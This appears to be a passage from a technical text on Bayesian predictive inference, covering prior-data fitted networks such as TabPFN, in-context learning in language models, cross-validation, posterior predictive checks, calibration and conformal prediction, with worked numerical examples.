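Prior-data fitted networks, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper, use a prior without computing a posterior. The designer writes a program that draws a data-generating process $\phi$ from the prior and then draws a data set from $\phi$. A neural network receives most of the examples with their labels and predicts the labels of the rest, and training adjusts its weights to improve the log score of those predictions. This repeats for many simulated data sets. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports about 130 million for TabPFN, the best-known network of this kind. To predict on a real data set, the user supplies the labelled examples and the new inputs, and the network returns probabilities in one pass without changing its weights.

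To see why this works, suppose the program draws a coin's heads probability uniformly, flips the coin four times, and repeats this a million times. About 250,000 of the sequences begin with three heads, and about 50,000 of those end in a tail. The network receives the same three flips in all 250,000 cases, so it must give the same probability of a tail each time, and the probability with the best average log score is 1/5. This is the posterior predictive probability, and the network learns it without being given any coin's bias.

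In general, the training loss is the network's expected log score over data sets drawn from the prior. By the expected-score theorem, this loss is smallest when the network returns the posterior predictive for every data set and test input that the program can produce.

The loss leads to the general form of this target, in which the test input, as well as $D$, can be evidence about $\phi$. Both *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) and *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a technical report by the company Neuralk-AI, give the familiar form, which weights $\phi$ by its posterior given $D$ alone. The difference matters here because these programs usually generate inputs and labels together. For the clinic's blood test, a network trained on such data would learn to predict 0.83 instead of 0.70.

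### Conditions that carry over and errors that are new

The network's predictions are subject to the same conditions as the posterior predictive they approximate. *Survival In-Context* (2026) calls the prior the central modelling assumption, because it defines the range of processes the network learns to recognise. For TabPFN and most of its successors, the prior is a distribution over structural causal models. A program draws a random graph of variables, computes each variable as a noisy random function of others, and picks some as inputs and one as the label.

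Small choices in the program can be substantial assumptions. Seldon's developers discard simulated tables whose label cannot be predicted from the inputs. This saves training time, but it also gives prior probability zero to the hypothesis that the inputs are useless. On a real table of pure noise, even the exact posterior predictive under this prior would tend to show some pattern. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, describes additions for data that change over time and for test inputs outside the training range. These prepare the network for covariate shift, but only for the kinds the developers simulated.

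The approximation adds a new kind of error because training minimizes the average loss over simulated tables. A process that generates one table in a million barely affects that loss, so the network may never learn to handle it. An exact Bayesian forecaster could still recognize the process from enough data. For example, suppose the label records whether an even or odd number of eight binary inputs equal 1, with 5% of labels flipped. Each row provides on average about 0.71 bits of evidence for this rule over random labels, so about 28 rows outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it.

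Neuralk-AI tested ten networks on this problem with tables of 2,000 rows. Three, including both tested versions of Seldon, reached the best achievable accuracy of 95.4%. Google's TabFM scored 93.8%, and the other six scored between 50.8% and 67.4%. With so many rows, a low prior probability for such rules can't easily explain the six low scores. Unless their priors exclude such rules almost entirely, these six networks failed to approximate their own posterior predictives. On a label that alternated rapidly as one input increased, Seldon scored 91.7% out of a possible 94.5%, while TabICLv2 scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

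*MultiModalPFN* (2026) explains that TabPFN treats the labelled rows as an unordered set, which satisfies the first exchangeability condition by design. The design does not enforce the condition on swapping the next two observations, so a network can still give predictions that do not fit any joint distribution.

These networks also usually predict each test row separately. In Seldon, test rows cannot influence one another, so the network gives no joint prediction and learns nothing from unlabelled rows. A user could build a joint prediction by drawing a label for one row, adding that row to the labelled data, and predicting the next, but small errors in how the network responds to each added row could accumulate.

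### Results on real tables

TabPFN's first version handled about 1,000 rows of clean numerical data. Version 2, published in *Nature* in 2025, handled up to 10,000 rows and was the first network of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees, the usual method for tables, on standard benchmarks. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* reported results with up to a million rows. On the 51 data sets of the TabArena benchmark, one pass of TabPFN-3 won more than 80% of comparisons with each of three tuned and combined tree methods, and 56% of comparisons with AutoGluon, which ran for four hours to tune and combine many models.

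Newer networks have since ranked higher. On 16 November 2026, LimiX-2 led TabArena's official leaderboard, according to *Seldon TFM family*. Seldon, trained only on synthetic tables, was fourth of 109 entries, and its error margin overlapped with those of the three above it. It won most of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5, a version from September. On BeyondArena, which also includes data ordered in time or collected in groups, Seldon ranked second on the 103 data sets with random splits and fourth on all 142. Its developers note that it doesn't model time or groups.

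The networks do not always outperform other methods. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with the tree method XGBoost on clinical data. XGBoost scored higher on two large intensive-care databases, with 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 scored higher on smaller diabetes and heart-disease data sets, but by less than the variation between runs.

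The leaderboards show that averaging over a broad simulated prior works very well in practice, but high ranks are weaker evidence that the predicted probabilities are accurate, because most of the scores don't test the width of the predictions. For two-class problems, TabArena scores only how well a method ranks the cases, so halving every probability would leave the score unchanged. For numerical labels it uses squared error, which depends only on the centre of the prediction. It uses the log score only for problems with three or more classes.

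### Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Given several labelled inputs and then a new input, it often continues with a suitable label. Like a prior-data fitted network, it is trained to minimise the log score of the next item across a wide variety of sequences. Several researchers have therefore proposed that the model infers the task from the examples and predicts as a Bayesian would. But its training text does not come from a known prior, so there is no exact posterior predictive to compare the model's predictions with.

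In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) tested two open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on simple problems that have a natural Bayesian reference. They gave the models sequences of independent symbols and recorded the probabilities for the next one. They compared these with the predictions of a Bayesian reference using the Jeffreys prior, which adds one half to every count, and with those of the maximum-likelihood plug-in. They averaged each model's predictions over different orderings of the examples, and mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into every predictor to avoid infinite losses. The table gives the results for four possible symbols, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

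| Examples | Distance from Bayesian reference, 7B | Same, 14B | How much closer to Bayes than to the plug-in, 7B | Same, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2 | under 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.132 | 0.762 | 0.860 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| 256 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The difference vanishes by 256 examples because the two references then make almost the same predictions. The large values at one example depend on the size of the plug-in's 1% mixture. After one symbol, the plug-in gives each of the other three a probability of 0.0025, all from that mixture, and a smaller mixture would make the gap larger. A predictor that ignored the example and gave every symbol a probability of 1/4 would be closer to the Bayesian reference than to the plug-in by 4.3 bits, a larger difference than either model's. The first row therefore shows only that the models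 reserve some probability for unseen symbols, which any form of smoothing would do.

The falling distances from the Bayesian reference are better evidence, because a predictor that ignored the data could not produce them. But they do not identify a particular prior. Chlon and colleagues note that Laplace's rule is itself a posterior predictive, and when they used it as the rival, the differences were small and went in both directions.

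Their regression tests are more informative about averaging. The models saw pairs of numbers with a noisy linear relation and had to predict the next digit. After four examples, the 7B model was 0.65 bits closer to the Bayesian predictive than to a least-squares plug-in, though it was still 0.77 bits away from the Bayesian predictive. The width of its predictions varied with the input partly as the Bayesian formula requires, with a correlation of 0.57.

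### Dependence on the order of examples

If the examples are exchangeable, the posterior predictive doesn't depend on their order. Reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's predictions, so those predictions can't all be exact posterior predictives for exchangeable data. Chlon and colleagues traced this to the signals that encode each item's position. In small networks trained from scratch, predictions varied with order under all four position encodings they tried, but barely beyond rounding error without one.

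They argue that such violations matter only as much as they cost in log score. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction for ordering $g$, and $\bar q$ the average over orderings. Then

$$\mathrm{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J,$$

where $J$ is the expected cost of using one ordering instead of the average, and is never negative. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, averaging over 16 orderings improved the 7B model's log score by only 0.0023 nats. When the prompt contained passages of evidence for factual questions, the gain was much larger, at 0.10 nats per token for a Qwen model and 0.01 for a Llama model.

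Averaging removes the dependence on order, but it doesn't make the predictions fully Bayesian, because the average could still fail the condition on swapping the next two observations, which concerns how predictions change as data arrive. Two 2024 papers, one by Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes and the other by Andrew Jesson and colleagues, tested a related property, whether language models' predictions form a martingale. Based on this work, Chlon and colleagues accept that the models can fail such tests and are not exact Bayesian predictors.

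Whether the failures matter depends on how far ahead the model must predict. For coin flips in a single order, the 14B model was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian prediction after 256 examples, which is negligible for one flip. If that rate persisted, it would add up to 11 bits over the next 1,000 flips, while the Bayesian forecaster's excess loss over the best fixed probability would grow by only about 1.1 bits. Predictive resampling is also riskier with such a model, because if its predictions are not a martingale, the simulated data can drift away from the initial prediction.

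## Checking predictions on data the model has not seen

Geisser preferred predictions to parameter estimates partly because a client can hold back some of the data and test predictions against them. Such a test usually estimates the expected log predictive density, $\mathrm{E}[\log p(y^* \mid x^*, D)]$, where the expectation is over new points from the true distribution. This is the negative of the expected log score.

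The simplest estimate is the average log score on held-out examples. Its drawback is that the model then has less data to learn from. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids most of this loss by omitting one example at a time, fitting the model to the rest ($D_{-i}$), and scoring its prediction for the omitted label:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}).$$

Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips. If we omit one of the heads, six heads and three tails remain. With a uniform prior, the posterior predictive probability of the omitted head is 7/11, and the same calculation gives an omitted tail 3/11. The table compares this prediction with two others, using average log scores (lower is better).

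| Prediction | Score on the flips used for fitting | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood plug-in | 0.611 | 0.735 |
| Posterior predictive, uniform prior | 0.613 | 0.706 |
| Fixed probability of 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Scoring the flips used for fitting reverses the order, because it rewards a prediction for adapting to them. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, explain that this bias can be negligible when the data greatly outnumber the effective parameters, but that rich models rarely have so much data. They also describe a shortcut that avoids fitting the model $n$ times:

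$$p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{E}\big[1/p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta) \,\big|\, D\big]}.$$

For one of the heads, the expectation is 11/7, and its reciprocal is again 7/11. When the expectation is estimated by averaging over posterior samples, the estimate becomes unreliable if a few samples dominate the average.

The fixed probability of 1/2 beats the posterior predictive by only 0.013 per flip, with a standard error of 0.13, so ten flips are too few to tell which predicts better. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found this standard error unreliable when data are few, when outliers reveal a misspecified model, and when the models make similar predictions. In the last case, the estimated difference can even move in the opposite direction from the true one. For example, if a fair coin lands heads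 nine times in ten flips, the uniform-prior prediction has a leave-one-out score of 0.42 and a true expected score of 0.99. With five heads, the prediction is exactly right, and the scores are 0.79 and 0.69.

The problem is worse when all three flips land heads. The plug-in gives each omitted head a probability of 1, for a perfect score of 0, while the posterior predictive scores 0.29. The difference is the same for all three flips, so its estimated standard error is zero. Cross-validation therefore favours the plug-in with no apparent uncertainty, because the data contain no tails, to which the plug-in wrongly gives a probability of 0.

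Leave-one-out scores also test only predictions for one label at a time. Holding out several examples at once can test the joint prediction for that group, but Vehtari and Ojanen note that no form of cross-validation can test a joint prediction for as many labels as the whole data set contains.

### Test points from somewhere else

A random split produces held-out examples that resemble the training examples, which is appropriate if future test points will resemble them too. This often isn't true for environmental maps, because researchers sample a few accessible areas densely and then predict for a whole continent. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of two global maps. In that study, holding out whole regions instead of random points reduced the share of variation that the predictions explained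 from 0.46 to 0.19 for the abundance of nematodes (small worms), and from 0.62 to 0.30 for a property of leaves. *CityRep* (2026) found that random splits also inflated the measured accuracy of predictions about cities, especially for densely sampled quantities such as population.

If the samples cover the map evenly, every place is near a training point, and holding out whole regions makes the predictions look worse than they are. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the split so that held-out points are about as far from their nearest training points as the places on the map are. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) instead weights the held-out errors to match the intended use. Similar reasoning applies to forecasts over time, where the held-out labels should come after the training labels.

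Neither remedy works if the data contain nothing like the test points. In the MNIST experiments, some edge pixels were black in every training image, so no split of those images could have shown how the model would predict when noise brightened those pixels. The forecaster would need at least a few labelled images with that noise.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

A score by itself doesn't reveal whether a prediction is good. In the earlier example with two groups of labels, a forecaster who used the model $N(\theta,1)$ had an expected log score of 3.42 and could not tell from this number that 2.05 was achievable. A posterior predictive check looks for a specific fault. The forecaster draws a parameter value from the posterior, simulates a data set $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same size as the real one, and computes some feature $T$ of it, such as its variance. Repeating this many times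 gives a distribution to compare with the real data, often through a p-value:

$$p = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big).$$

With 100 labels from the two groups, the simulated data sets have variances close to 1, while the real data set has a variance of about 5. The p-value is practically zero, and the forecaster also learns that the predictions are too narrow. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness*, motivated such checks with reconstructions of brain scans, for which a classical test is hard to construct.

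The main objection to this check is that it uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Suppose the forecaster checks the mean of the 100 labels instead of their variance. With a flat prior, the simulated means are centred on the observed mean, so the p-value is exactly 0.5 whatever the data are. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives a similar example, in which the p-value for the mean of a normal model approaches 0.5 even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails. In general, p-values from these checks cluster around 0.5 when the model is right, so a faulty model can pass too easily. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) proposes correcting the p-values by simulation, but Moran and colleagues point out that rescaling cannot distinguish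 a right model from a wrong one if the p-value behaves the same way for both.

A proposed held-out check fits the model to one part of the data and computes $T$ on the other. In a regression with 50 examples and 100 weights, a very wide prior caused the model to overfit. The held-out check detected this, but the ordinary check didn't, even after correction. Under regularity conditions, the held-out check's p-values are uniform in large samples when the model is right, so a 5% threshold wrongly rejects the model about 5% of the time.

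Splitting the data leaves less in each part, makes the result depend on the split, and prevents $T$ from being a feature of the whole data set. The choice of feature also still matters. For the two groups, a held-out check of the mean with equal halves and a 5% threshold would detect the fault only 38% of the time, however large the sample, whereas the ordinary check of the variance detects it almost always. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) describes another kind of check, whose p-values are uniform for a correct model at any sample size if the posterior is exact.

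In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013), Andrew Gelman argues that whether non-uniform p-values are a defect depends on the application. For example, a vague prior can still lead to accurate predictions, and a check that rarely rejects them is then behaving well. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he says the disagreement is about whether the purpose is to reject models at a fixed rate or to explore how they misfit. For exploration, the ordinary check seems adequate as long as nobody treats a p-value near 0.5 as evidence that the model is right.

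### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the predictions imply. Of the patients to whom a doctor gives a 90% chance of disease, for instance, 90% should have it. For numerical labels, statisticians use the probability integral transform, which is the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred:

$$u = \int_{-\infty}^{y^*} p(y \mid x^*, D)\, dy.$$

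If the predictions are right, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the predictions are too narrow, and too many near 1/2 mean they are too wide. With the prediction $N(0,1)$ for the two groups, 84% of the values are below 0.16 or above 0.84, compared with 32% if the predictions were calibrated.

Using the data twice affects this check too. If a model with an unknown mean and a flat prior predicts each of five normal labels from all five, the average squared error is only two thirds of the predicted variance, which pulls $u$ towards 1/2. Leaving out the label being predicted makes the error and the variance agree exactly. The leave-one-out values are still not independent. In this example, the five errors always add up to zero. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that this dependence makes standard tests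 of uniformity reject too rarely, and they develop tests that allow for it.

A calibrated prediction can still be uninformative. At a clinic where half the patients have a disease, a doctor who ignores a useful blood test and gives everyone a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, with an average log score of 0.69 (lower is better). A doctor who uses the test to give probabilities of 90% or 10%, and is also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.33. Calibration over all test points can also hide errors at particular inputs, if predictions are too wide at some and too narrow at others. Checking calibration within groups of similar inputs helps if each group contains enough examples.

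### Criticism from outside the model

Some Bayesians object to all of these checks. In the strict view, a forecaster who doubts a model should give the alternatives some prior probability, and Bayes' rule will then shift belief towards them if the data support them. Someone who plans to abandon the posterior predictive whenever a check fails plans to depart from conditioning, contrary to the betting argument. They also object that a p-value depends on data that could have occurred but didn't, whereas the posterior depends only on the observed data.

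The statistician George Box argued in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982) that science needs two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism, and that Bayes' rule fully handles only estimation. In one of his examples, the prior for a success probability has mean 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 observations. Before any data are seen, the model implies a probability for each possible number of successes in ten trials. Three successes would be unremarkable, because outcomes no more probable than that have a total probability of 0.42. For eight successes, the total is 0.0013. Yet the posterior after eight successes has a mean of 0.4 and looks ordinary, so a forecaster could not tell from the posterior alone that the prior and the data conflict.

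Box rejected the suggestion that forecasters should list the alternative models in advance, because they cannot list models they have not thought of. Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks certain. If a fourth model, which nobody considered, is a thousand times as probable as the other three together, including it would reduce the third model's probability to about 0.001. Checking the third model against the data might have exposed its faults and suggested the fourth. Box accepted that such checks depend on data that did not occur, because he thought the principle forbidding this applies only while the forecaster assumes the model is true.

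Box's position is stronger for most applied work. The betting argument applies to people whose joint distribution expresses everything they believe, and few people believe that their regression is the only possible model. But the strict view correctly identifies a drawback of revising a model after a failed check. The forecaster has used the data to choose the revised model, so it needs a test on fresh data.

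### A test that compares two posteriors

In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) test for misspecification by comparing the ordinary posterior with a predictively oriented one. The test requires no held-out data or list of alternative models. In large samples, the two posteriors should give the same predictions if the model is right, and different ones if some average over parameter values describes the data better than any single value.

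The test measures the average distance between the two predictions at the training inputs. To learn how large this distance should be if the model is correct, the forecaster simulates many data sets from the model at the posterior mean and computes both posteriors for each. The test rejects the model if the real distance is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones. In three simulated regression tasks, the distance was far in the tail of the simulated distances when the regression function was wrong. Faults were easier to detect with more data and harder to detect with more parameters.

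Liu and colleagues also tried the comparison on a simulated seismology problem, inferring underground wave speeds from 256 travel times between 16 sensors. The full test would have required too much computation, so they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. The maps were almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions and clearly different when it had the wrong ones. This visual comparison takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary analysis, and its error rate is not controlled.

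The proof that the full test's false-alarm rate is correct in large samples covers only regressions that are linear in the parameters, excludes Gaussian priors, and assumes a rate of convergence that nobody has yet established. The test also misses faults that averaging over parameters cannot fix. For example, if the labels come from $N(0, 0.5)$ and the model is $N(\theta,1)$, every average over $\theta$ is at least as wide as the model, so both posteriors concentrate at 0 and give the same prediction, which is too wide. A posterior predictive check of the variance would easily find this fault.

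### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, takes a different approach. Instead of checking whether the model is right, it produces intervals whose coverage doesn't depend on the model. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits any model to part of the data and sets aside another 99 examples. For each of these, the forecaster records the absolute difference between the label and its prediction. The 95th smallest difference, $q$, then gives the interval for a test point:

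$$\text{prediction} - q \;\le\; y^* \;\le\; \text{prediction} + q.$$

If the test point and the 99 examples are exchangeable, the test point's difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability 95%, or more if there are ties. The proof requires neither a prior nor a true parameter value.

The posterior predictive has no such protection. For the two groups, the 95% interval from the prediction $N(0,1)$ runs from about $-2$ to 2 and contains only 48% of labels. With many examples set aside, the conformal interval around the same centre runs from about $-3.6$ to 3.6 and contains 95%, but it does not show that there are two groups. An interval does not give the probability of each label, so it cannot replace the posterior predictive in decisions that depend on those probabilities. The conformal interval also doesn't separate noise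 from uncertainty about the parameter.

The guarantee is an average over test points and over the examples set aside. With 99 such examples, the intervals' actual coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. Coverage can vary much more between kinds of patient. Suppose 90% of patients are young, with prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and 10% are old, with a standard deviation of 5. An interval of about $\pm 3.4$ for everyone has 95% coverage overall, but it contains the labels of nearly all the young patients and only about half of the old ones. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which can fail in practice. Under covariate shift, the method needs importance weights, and if the clinic's supplier changes the blood test, the old errors don't show how large the new ones will be.

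A forecaster can combine the two methods by using the posterior predictive to define the error, for example by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation. If the model has learned that predictions for old patients are less certain, this gives intervals of about $\pm 2$ for the young and $\pm 10$ for the old, with 95% coverage in both groups. If the predicted standard deviations are wrong, coverage within a group can fall below 95%, but the overall guarantee still holds.

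Setting examples aside leaves fewer for fitting the model. A fuller version adds the test point to the training data with each possible label in turn, and keeps the labels whose predictive density is not unusually low compared with the densities of the training labels. This would require refitting the model for every candidate label, but in 2021 Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes showed how to avoid the refitting by reweighting samples from a single posterior, much as the shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation does. A good model and prior make the intervals narrower, but the coverage guarantee requires only exchangeability, apart from the error in the reweighting.
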